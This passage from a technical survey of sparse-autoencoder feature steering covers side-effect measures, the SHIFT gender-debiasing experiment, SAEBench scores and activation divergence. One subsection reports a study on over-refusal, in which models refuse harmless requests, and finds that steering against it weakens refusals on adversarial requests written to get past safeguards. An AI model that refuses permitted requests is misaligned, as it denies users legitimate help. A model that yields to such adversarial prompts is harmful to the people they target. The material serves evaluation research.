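| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

A rank correlation of around 0.6 can help researchers avoid the worst features, but it is too weak to predict how a particular feature will behave. Features picked as clean had 26 percent less collateral effect than those picked as messy in Llama, 13 percent less in GPT-2 Small and 4 percent less in Gemma. In Pythia, the two groups differed reliably only in stability.

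The correlation of 0.63 for Llama may be inflated. Feature directions in that SAE have different lengths, so adding each one once makes a larger edit for some features than for others, and larger edits tend to change more features. The second test avoids this problem, since Llama's clean and messy picks had almost the same average effect on the logits. The best single predictor of the number of features changed was crowding in GPT-2 Small, but the direct effect on the logits in Pythia and Llama. Anyone using the method on a new model would probably have to steer a few hundred features first to train the regression.

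Gemma's stability is so low that the edits may have had no consistent effect. The table's stability scores ignore the sign of the cosine. With the sign included, the clean picks scored 0.10 and the messy ones 0.08. Even if the effects on the 256 test texts had pointed in unrelated directions, the score would have been about 0.06, because each text's effect is compared with an average that includes it. The edits were also very small, with an average KL divergence of about 0.001 from Gemma's normal output. A feature swap needs a much larger effect to change the answer, so the predictions may not hold for feature swaps.

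The fixed threshold makes edits of different strengths hard to compare. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, going from half to full strength raised the clean picks' collateral from 0.76 to 1.71, even though the measure divides by the size of the effect. A stronger edit enlarges many small changes, and those that pass 0.05 start to count. At double strength, the difference in collateral between clean and messy picks was no longer reliable. Reporting counts at several thresholds would help, as would reporting them for random directions of the same length.

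A small effect on other features isn't always desirable. A feature that promotes its tokens directly, without going through later features, would score well on this measure, but testing a circuit requires the intermediate features to respond.

### Learning a map from edits to features

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measure how steering changes the SAE features active in the text a model generates. They add a steering vector, which can be any direction, to the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and generate hundreds of short texts. They then run these texts back through the model, record each SAE feature's average activation, and subtract its average on texts generated without steering. This method misses internal changes that don't affect the text.

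One of their examples is a feature that is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Adding it made the model write years, so the features that increased included several for digits but not the month feature itself. This makes sense because a year often comes next in a date. However, the largest increase, more than three times any other, was in a feature that is active on 45 percent of tokens with no clear pattern. The largest effect of an intervention can therefore be one that nobody can interpret.

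Chalnev and colleagues measured these effects for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear map:

y ≈ xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, y is the list of changes in 16,384 features, and b contains the changes that steering tends to cause whatever the vector. To raise feature j, they use the map to construct a new vector:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first term is the direction that the map associates with an increase in feature j. The second is the direction associated with the common side effects, so subtracting it should reduce them. The formula does not specifically remove side effects unique to feature j.

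They tested this method on nine steering goals, such as making the model write about London or weddings. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the texts met the goal and how coherent they were, and the two ratings were multiplied to give a score from 0 to 1. At the best strength for each goal, the new vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the SAE features' own directions and 0.22 for vectors from contrasting prompts. For London, the scores were 0.54, 0.01 and 0.05 respectively. The London feature's own direction didn't make the model mention London even at high strengths, so a feature with the right label can be nearly useless for producing the concept.

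These scores measure whether the text is coherent, not whether the edit changed only the intended concept. Every text began with "I think", so there was no original content for the edit to preserve. At very high strengths, the new London vector made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. A judge looking for London would count this as a success, even though the edit also added fashion and art.

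Later methods have combined or replaced parts of this approach. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, describes FGAA, a method by Soo and colleagues (2025), as combining the learned map with a selection of features from contrasting datasets. Morise's own method doesn't learn a map from generated text. It estimates an edit's effect from the SAE's weights, by converting the edit into an activation and back into features. It then compares how often each feature is active in two sets of texts:

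jᵢ = H((pᵢ + qᵢ)/2) − ½H(pᵢ) − ½H(qᵢ)

Here, pᵢ and qᵢ are the rates at which feature i is active in the two sets, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The sum over all features, a form of Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if every feature is active equally often in both sets. This measure needs no threshold for the size of a change, but it does not detect changes in the strength of features that stay active.

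Morise also tested how far an edit spreads through Llama 3.1 8B. After adding a vector to a single token at layer 16, Morise measured the divergence from a target set of texts at that layer and four later ones. Divergence varied with the vector's strength in a similar way at every layer measured, and was lowest at about the same strength, so the edit's effect persisted through the later layers. Little of it carried over to the next token. Each layer has its own SAE, so the amounts of divergence can't be compared between layers, and the total divergence doesn't show which features changed.

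### The trade-off with general ability

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early test of behavioural side effects. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, using steering factors from −20 to 20, and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed relatively little for all 29 features at factors between −5 and 5. Outside that range it fell sharply, sometimes until the model became unusable.

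Steering within the range still caused side effects. Moving a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9 percent. The team found these effects because they ran every test on every feature. If they had tested the abortion feature only on abortion and general knowledge, it would have looked much more selective.

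The abortion result might be partly legitimate. Opinions on abortion and immigration are correlated, so the feature may represent a wider political outlook than its label suggests, and the edit may have changed only that outlook.

The trade-off with general ability is worse for some features than for others. Steering a feature for presenting multiple perspectives lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. But Anthropic's estimates are noisy because they are based on only ten sampled answers per question.

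Later studies have found similar side effects. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered refusals with SAE features, which improved the targeted safety behaviour but degraded unrelated abilities. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares prompting with a tool that selects and steers features automatically, and finds that the tool does not reliably keep the text coherent. Morise found that raising the steering strength produced more questions of the intended type but eventually made them less fluent. Two of the seven question types lost fluency at lower strengths than the others, so the safe range probably varies more than Anthropic's first result suggested. Chalnev and colleagues found that models are more sensitive to some directions than others. For their map, they set each vector's strength separately so that all of them raised the prediction loss by the same amount.

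Steering sometimes works better than simpler methods. On Gemma-2-9B, Morise's steering did better than a direct instruction on five of the seven question types, and fluency and format scores stayed at 4.9 or higher out of 5. But each steering score was the best from many combinations of settings, so it may overstate how well one fixed setting would do.

### Side effects in radiology reports

General benchmarks can show that a model has lost an ability, but not whether an edit changed other content in the same text. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tested for such changes in MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings in radiology reports from chest X-rays. They chose 67 SAE features, mostly those with the most reliable labels, to see how well steering could work in the best case.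 They then added each feature's direction at every token while the model wrote reports for 7,906 X-ray studies.

The language model GPT-4o compared the steered and unsteered versions of each report. It gave an on-target score for changes related to the feature's label and an off-target score for all other changes in content, both from 0 to 1. Differences in wording alone were not supposed to count. Bouzid and colleagues then converted each score to yes or no using a cutoff of 0.1.

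Off-target changes were more common than on-target ones overall, and about 35 percent of cases showed no change. The most selective feature changed only the intended content in 11.3 percent of reports. For a feature labelled as detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), 27.4 percent of reports showed both on-target and off-target changes. At least three features altered other content in more than half of the reports while almost never producing the intended change. In one report, steering with one of these, labelled as immediate notification of findings by telephone, added mentions of a collapsed lung and fluid on the left side but did not add any mention of a telephone call.

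An off-target change can reflect a real correlation between concepts. For example, intervening on the pleural effusion feature led the model to add an effusion to one report, as intended, but also to suggest atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that often accompanies an effusion. The judge gave this an off-target score of 0.2. Bouzid and colleagues attribute the added atelectasis to the known clinical correlation, but say that most off-target changes have no such explanation.

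A score of 0.2 is above the cutoff, so this report counts as an off-target case, as does the telephone example, which scored 0.7. The proportions therefore show how often something else changed, but not how serious the change was. A short original report could also produce a large off-target score. If the original said only that nothing significant had changed, and the steered version described the lungs in detail, the judge treated the extra detail as a change.

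The judge's instructions were also inconsistent. The score was described as the degree to which the rest of the report "stayed unchanged", but 0 meant no change and 1 meant strong changes. Ten worked examples probably made the intended meaning clear, though some errors could remain. Having radiologists score a sample of the same reports would help, as would having the judge score reports steered with random directions as a matched control.

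A "no change" result can also be correct. If a report already describes fluid around both lungs, adding the effusion feature should not change it. A fair success rate would include only reports that the edit should change.

### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, divide behavioural side effects according to where a researcher looks for them.

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
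- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same where it should. RAVEL's isolation score is a measure of this kind.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

For each kind of specificity, they subtract the unedited model's score from the steered model's score. In their main test, they steer a model to reduce over-refusal, in which it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The steered model should answer more of these harmless requests but still refuse harmful ones. To measure robust specificity, they use adversarial versions of harmful requests, written to get past a model's refusals.

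They tested five steering methods on four models. One method takes the difference between average activations on examples with and without the intended behaviour. It produced these changes, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety on ordinary harmful requests | Safety on adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.08 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
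| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.32 | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.18 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.16 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, safety on adversarial requests fell from 0.55 to 0.27, while scores on the other tests fell only slightly. Safety on these requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 0.05 and 0.30. A researcher who had run only the general and control tests would have concluded that most of these edits were selective.

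Goyal and Daumé had tried to prevent this side effect by including harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples for these vectors. This mostly worked for ordinary harmful requests but not for adversarial ones. In Qwen, the activations for adversarial requests were close to those for harmless requests, so an edit that made the model more willing to answer harmless requests probably affected adversarial ones too.

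In a second experiment with a similar result, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models could still answer questions without added information, but they became more vulnerable to irrelevant or misleading information in the prompt.

All five methods use steering vectors trained on labelled examples rather than SAE features, so the numbers don't measure how often a feature swap would fail this way. The same three checks would still be useful for the Dallas prompt. A general test could give the edited model arithmetic problems, and a control test could use questions about facts that depend on Dallas but not on its state. A robust test could repeat the control questions in another language or in the middle of a long conversation.

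Researchers can detect only the effects they measure, but random sampling lets them put an upper limit on how often those effects occur. If 300 randomly chosen prompts show no off-target change, the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This limit doesn't apply to adversarial prompts, because people choose them for their unusual effects.

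## What did removing gender features from a classifier show?

Side effects are easier to score when every test example has one label for the concept that should change and another for the concept that should stay the same. Marks and colleagues built such a test from short professional biographies. They used a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) to try to stop a classifier from relying on a person's gender without making it worse at recognising the person's profession.

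### A classifier that learns the wrong thing

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public collection that labels each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues made two sets:

- The ambiguous set, for training, contains only male professors and female nurses.
- The balanced set, for testing, contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

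The classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations and compares it with a cutoff. Its input is Pythia-70M's residual stream after the second-to-last layer, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

On the ambiguous set, a probe that detects women does exactly as well as one that detects nurses, so nothing in the training data favours profession over gender. On the balanced set, where gender does not predict profession, a perfect profession classifier would match the profession label on every biography and the gender label on half of them. The trained probe matched gender 87.4 percent of the time and profession only 61.9 percent.

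SHIFT then has four steps.

1. Find the circuit for the classifier's answers on the ambiguous set, scoring each feature by the estimated effect of setting it to zero. In Pythia, this circuit had 67 features.
2. Label each feature and judge whether it is relevant to profession. One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so the team marked it for removal. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". In total, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.
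3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the edited activations, still using only the ambiguous set.

No step uses labels from the balanced set. Marks and colleagues designed the method for cases where such labels don't exist, and where nobody knows beforehand which unwanted signal the classifier has learned.

### The results

The team ran the same experiment in Gemma-2-2B and removed 43 of the 46 features in the circuit. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

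| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
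| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Since the four groups are the same size, the profession accuracy P and the gender accuracy G also show where the classifier makes its mistakes:

accuracy on male professors and female nurses = P + G − 0.5

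accuracy on male nurses and female professors = P − G + 0.5

In Pythia, the original probe correctly classified 99 percent of the people who fit the training pattern and 25 percent of those who didn't. After SHIFT, these figures were 92.5 and 84.5 percent. The probe had lost a clue that was always correct for the people who fit the pattern, so the fall from 99 to 92.5 percent isn't a sign of damage. An oracle probe trained on the balanced set scored 92.4 percent on the same groups.

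The Gemma edit had larger side effects. Accuracy on the people who fit the pattern dropped from 99.6 to 77.5 percent, while the oracle's was 95.6 percent. By the same arithmetic, accuracy was 50 percent for one of the other two groups and about 99 percent for the other, so the edited classifier probably predicted one profession too often. That can happen when an edit shifts the activations but the probe keeps its old cutoff. Retraining raised profession accuracy to the oracle's level, so the edited activations still contained enough information about profession.

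### What each comparison isolates

Removing 55 random SAE features instead had almost no effect, so zeroing just any 55 features does not stop the probe from using gender. This is a weak control, though, because most SAE features are inactive on any given text, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

The random control also provides little evidence about the human judgement in step 2. The team removed 82 percent of the Pythia circuit and 93 percent of the Gemma circuit, so deleting each circuit completely would have been a similar edit. Results for that deletion would show how much it mattered which features the team kept.

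The feature skyline tests the human judgement in SHIFT more directly. It removes the same number of circuit features but uses the balanced labels to choose those with the largest effect on gender accuracy. SHIFT matched the skyline's profession accuracy of 88.5 percent in Pythia but was about five points worse in Gemma. SHIFT had a better worst-group score in Pythia, but the skyline's 62.9 percent is hard to reconcile with its other two Pythia scores, which imply at least 68 percent if the groups are equal in size.

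The neuron skyline tests the effect of removing neurons instead of features. It also uses the balanced labels, and it removes neurons by setting them to their average values. It did much worse than SHIFT in Pythia, and in Gemma it left the classifier slightly more dependent on gender than before. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons with the most influence on gender are also useful for profession. But removing equal numbers of neurons and features does not change the model equally. Gemma's agreement circuit needed about a hundred times as many neurons as features, so removing 43 neurons may have been too small a change.

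Concept bottleneck probing replaces each activation with its similarity to 20 words about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers. In Gemma, it did better than the version of SHIFT that skips retraining. Retrained SHIFT is a fairer comparison, since both methods then fit a classifier to the altered input, and it did better than concept bottleneck probing by about five points in Gemma and ten in Pythia.

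### Removing gender and ceasing to rely on it

Activations can still contain gender information when gender accuracy is near 50 percent. The score comes from the profession classifier's answers, and any good profession classifier scores about 50 percent on the balanced set. The oracle scored 49.4 percent with unedited activations.

The direct test of whether gender information remains would be to train a new probe to predict gender from the edited activations. Step 4 comes close, because it retrains the probe on the ambiguous set, where gender still predicts the label perfectly and the probe could have used it again. The retrained probe's gender accuracy was only 52.0 percent in Pythia, so any remaining gender information must have been harder to use than profession.

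The result is therefore good evidence that the edit was selective between two concepts, as measured by one classifier, but weaker evidence that only gender changed. Biographies also convey a person's age, nationality and field of work, which the experiment did not score. The experiment also did not test what the edited model writes. The probe reads an internal activation, so Pythia could have become less fluent or started using the wrong pronouns without any change in the table.

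Both models are also small. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used the larger Gemma-2-9B and scored bias separately from the ability to recognise demographic groups. When they removed features chosen for their estimated causal effect, the model stereotyped professions less by race and gender but still recognised the demographic associations of names. For education bias, removing features chosen by correlation worked better. These scores test isolation more directly than SHIFT's, because a model that had lost the concept of gender would fail the recognition test. The results also suggest that the best way to choose features depends on the bias.

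### Would deleting "she" have worked as well?

The most serious objection to the experiment is that it was too easy. Gender in these biographies shows mostly in single words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", so an SAE whose features only identified the current token could have passed the test.

Critics tested this by rerunning the Pythia experiment with only parts of the edit. Ten of the 55 removed features belong to the SAE on the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens there, so these features can only respond to individual tokens.

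| Features removed | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |

Removing only the ten embedding features produced most of the improvement. Removing only the other 45 also helped a lot, but the two gains add up to much more than the gain from removing all 55, so the later features probably carry forward much of the same information.

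The critics then tried the task without SAEs. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a probe on the ambiguous set, using activations from an earlier layer. Its accuracy on profession was 93.7 percent, and 89.2 percent in the worst group, nearly the same as SHIFT with retraining. Averaging activations over tokens makes the task easier, because the mix of words in a text is enough to predict profession. With a different model, a probe trained only on the embeddings reached 92.7 percent after the same deletions.

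Marks and colleagues' description of the circuit supports the objection. They note that many of its nodes simply detect gendered pronouns or names, and only a few respond to profession. This may also be why the features were so easy to label. Raters gave the strongest features for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for those in the agreement circuit.

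One reasonable reply is that deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant to reveal the unwanted signal when someone reads the features. Another is that, at the layer Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.1 percent for retrained SHIFT. The critics themselves say their results are evidence against using the dataset as a test and don't show that SHIFT is a bad method.

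I think the objection succeeds against the broader claim, since the experiment gives little evidence about concepts that a model has to infer.

The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the Dallas prompt, for example, so the model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas before a swap can change the state. A harder version of the gender test would use a reward model, which scores answers during training, and try to separate a preference for correct answers from a preference for answers that agree with the user.

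Image classifiers provide another test, because images contain no pronouns to delete. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), built feature circuits for image classifiers and had people edit them to remove misleading cues. They also checked the links inside each circuit by removing the features at one layer and measuring how far the circuit's later features fell. In a standard vision transformer, the later features fell by an average of 54.5 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for a circuit of randomly chosen features. The links are better than chance, but much of the fall would also have happened with a random circuit.

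### Turning the experiment into two scores

*SAEBench* adapts SHIFT into two automatic tests of an SAE. Both set features to zero because strongly steering a few features can change an answer even when the concept is spread over many others, which also matters for swaps. Zeroing, by contrast, removes the concept only if the chosen features contain all of it.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts, like SHIFT, with a probe trained on biased data. A program replaces the human judge and zeroes the k features that contribute most to a probe for the unwanted concept. The score is

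SCR = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where each A is an accuracy on the intended label: after the edit, before it, and for a probe trained without the bias. A score of 1 means that the edit recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias. By this formula, the original SHIFT edit scores 0.86 in Pythia and 0.30 in Gemma before retraining. The ten embedding features would score about 0.76, so a high SCR on these biographies doesn't rule out a token-level explanation either.

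Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and zeroes the features most important to one class at a time:

TPP = average drop in accuracy of the targeted probe − average drop in accuracy of the other probes

If removing the nurse features lowers the nurse probe's accuracy from 95 to 65 percent and the other probes' accuracy from 95 to 92 percent, the score for that class is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. An edit scores zero if it does nothing or damages every probe equally. This avoids the problem with RAVEL's average, which gives about 0.5 to an edit that does nothing.

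*SAEBench* applies these tests to more than 200 SAEs, mostly with k = 20. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, did best on both scores, although they were slightly worse at reconstructing activations. Their advantage grew with dictionary size. More accurate reconstruction therefore does not necessarily make an SAE better for selective edits.

Neither test runs the rest of the language model after the edit, so both take little compute but can't detect a change in its output. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses both scores, adds the SAE's original error term back after zeroing the features, so any gender information in the error stays available to the probe.

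### Do the scores identify better features?

Chanin tested both scores on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Each of the 35 SAEs in this test had room for only 4,096 features, so Chanin compared each one with the 4,096 most frequent features. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones.

| Features zeroed | SCR | TPP |
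|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

SCR looks acceptable with ten features, although a perfect dictionary still scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. In variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. With ten features, TPP was unrelated to quality. At all three sizes, it tracked quality better for features that the SAEs had no room to learn than for features they did have room to learn.

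SCR may have failed partly because it removes a fixed number of features. If a perfect dictionary represents the unwanted concept with one feature, zeroing ten also removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need to predict the intended label. Zeroing ten features would remove fewer unrelated ones in a worse dictionary that spreads the concept over ten. In SHIFT, a person instead decides how many features to remove.

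The scores were also unreliable on SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features zeroed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With 50 zeroed, TPP scores varied so much across runs on the same SAE that a difference between two single runs had to reach 0.083 to be reliable, while the average score was only 0.094. Chanin recommends against using either test to compare SAEs.

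This weakens *SAEBench*'s evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better, though these SAEs also did best on RAVEL and other tests that Chanin found less noisy. It doesn't undermine the original SHIFT result in the same way, because Marks and colleagues measured what one edit did to one classifier and didn't use the score to rank dictionaries.

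## Does the edit push the model into states it never reaches by itself?

SHIFT only sets features to zero. A feature swap also amplifies features, often beyond their usual activations, and combines them with others that rarely appear beside them. The edited activation may then diverge from any that the model produces on ordinary inputs, a problem known as divergence. This matters for the fifth criterion because later layers may respond to such an activation in ways that reveal little about how the model normally reaches its answer.

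### Two ordinary activations can combine into one that never occurs

Grant and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a disc. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, and the ordinary activations for some concept fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. A researcher patches one coordinate, taking the first from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), whose distance from the centre is

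√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

so it lies outside the disc. Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the combination doesn't.

How often a patch produces a point outside the region of ordinary activations depends on the region's shape. If ordinary activations cover a disc evenly, only about 9 percent of random pairs produce a point outside it. If they form a thin ring, nearly every patch misses the ring.

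Grant and colleagues also prove that patching is guaranteed to stay inside a region only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. They build an arbitrary combination one coordinate at a time, patching in each value from a point in the region that has it. If no patch leaves the region, the finished combination must be inside it too. A convex region, meaning one without holes or dents, therefore has to be a box with sides parallel to the axes. DAS chooses its own axes, which could help with a tilted box but not with a disc, because rotating the axes doesn't change a disc's shape.

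A language model's activations probably don't cover every combination of features, because some concepts tend to occur together. Text that mentions Dallas usually mentions Texas too, so a swap that keeps Dallas but replaces Texas with California creates a combination that few texts produce. The more exactly an edit changes only the U.S. state, the less the result resembles an ordinary activation, so some divergence comes from isolating the concept. A prompt such as "Suppose Dallas were in California" might produce a similar combination without an edit, and researchers could compare the edited activation with that one.

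### Measuring the distance

To measure divergence in real models, Grant and colleagues compare a set of edited activations with the natural activations that the edits should imitate. Their main measure is the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), named after the work of moving one pile of earth into the shape of another:

EMD = smallest possible average of ‖hᵢ − ĥⱼ‖ over all ways of matching the natural activations hᵢ to the edited activations ĥⱼ

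Two samples of natural activations also differ by chance, so the team uses the EMD between two natural sets as a baseline. They also measure the straight-line distance between each edited activation and its natural counterpart. The two measures can disagree. For example, an edit that assigned natural activations to the wrong prompts would have an EMD of zero but large individual distances.

They applied these measures to three common methods.

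| Method | Model | What the method does to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Adds the average difference between two conditions |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | Converts it to features and back, without an edit |
| Boundless DAS, which also learns the size of each subspace | A 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model | Replaces the part in a trained subspace |

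The EMD was higher than the natural baseline for SAE reconstruction, mean-difference patching and DAS. SAE reconstruction alone caused divergence, without any change to the features. Mean-difference patching and DAS diverged despite being good at producing the intended behaviour, so a high success rate is no evidence that the edited activations are natural.

Grant and colleagues note that these results show only that divergence occurs, and that the methods' conclusions may still be correct. Distance in activation space counts every direction equally, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. A small divergence can therefore change the computation more than a large one.

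### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. Suppose the next layer only adds two coordinates together. It gives 5 for the activation (2, 3) and also for (7, −2), even if the second never occurs naturally. More generally, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, then any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

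The same applies when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, because changing its size then makes no difference. Sometimes a researcher who believes that the model ignores a certain direction tests this by deliberately giving that direction an unusual value.

Whether the change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. The activation (7, −2) is acceptable for showing that the layer computes a sum, but using it to measure how much the first coordinate normally contributes would give the wrong answer. Grant and colleagues argue that no complete list of harmless divergences can exist, because the list would change with the claim.

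They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that the experiment doesn't detect. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but influences the output after an edit. Their example is a tiny network with three units, which take a four-number activation h:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

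unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network predicts class A if the three outputs have a positive sum, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The edit is meant to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
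|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit produces the intended output in both cases. In the first case, it works only through unit 3, which is zero for all four natural activations. In the second, it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for one of the natural A activations. Both edited activations diverge, since no natural activation has those values, but only the first would mislead someone about which unit the network uses.

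The edit can also change the model's output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. Both unit 3 and the context number raise the score for C. When the context number is 0, the first edited activation still gives A, as intended. When it is 0.9, the same activation gives C, although no natural activation does so in that context. They call this a dormant behavioural change. It isn't feasible to test every context to find all such changes. They therefore recommend that researchers report how far edited activations diverge from natural ones and test their edits in varied contexts.

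No one knows how often this happens in language models. Grant and colleagues chose this network's weights by hand, and although they found divergence in Llama models, they did not show that it activated a hidden pathway.

### Why researchers make strong edits

Strengthening the intervention is the most direct way to increase divergence. Multiplying a feature's activation by M moves the model's activation by |M − 1| times the feature's original contribution. Setting the feature to zero moves it by one times that contribution, while factors of −1, −5 and 15 move it by two, six and fourteen times. Grant and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues' use of factors of up to 15 as a case where large divergence seems possible.

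Ameisen and colleagues mostly used a strength of −1 in their acronym tests. On the "say _A" group, this hardly changed the answer, but a strength of −5 had an effect. The "say _A" group contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and influences the answer only indirectly, through "say DA_". They describe their choice of strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the prediction, and features that weren't already active often had to be set well above their typical activations.

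They suspect that their edits capture only part of a mechanism, even when the features have the expected role. One reason is that the features leave some variance unexplained. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model. Constrained patching also covers only some of the layers that a feature writes to, and the edited group may include only some of the many features that share a role.

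A simple calculation shows how much compensation missing features would justify. Suppose the chosen features carry a share c of the model's "Texas" signal, and the edit leaves the rest alone. After multiplying the chosen features by M, the remaining signal is

Mc + (1 − c)

which is zero when M = −(1 − c)/c. If the features carry 80 percent of the signal, a factor of −0.25 is enough to cancel it. A factor of −1 is right only if they carry half, and −5 only if they carry a sixth. With 80 percent captured, a factor of −1 changes the signal from 1 to −0.6, so the edit reverses Texas instead of removing it. Researchers don't know c for a particular concept, and the average reconstruction error doesn't reveal it.

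Even the best factor compensates for the missing part only in later layers that read the captured and missing parts in the proportion the calculation assumes. A layer that reads mainly the captured part receives a reversed signal, while one that reads mainly the missing part still receives the signal for Texas. If we could find the missing features, adding them to the group would be better than pushing the known ones harder.

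Strong edits can also weaken unrelated information. Many models divide the residual stream by its overall size before each layer processes it. Ameisen and colleagues describe a conjecture that layers use this normalisation to weaken old information, by writing new information at a larger scale. A strong edit would have the same effect. If an activation has length 10 and an edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the new length is about 14.1. After normalisation, everything that was there before, including the information about Dallas and the question, is about 29 percent weaker.

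Weak edits can also be unnatural. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, warns that patching can produce activations outside the normal range, especially when it sets a component to zero. Zero is the usual value for an SAE feature, but the whole output of an attention head may never be zero.

### Effects that appear only when features change together

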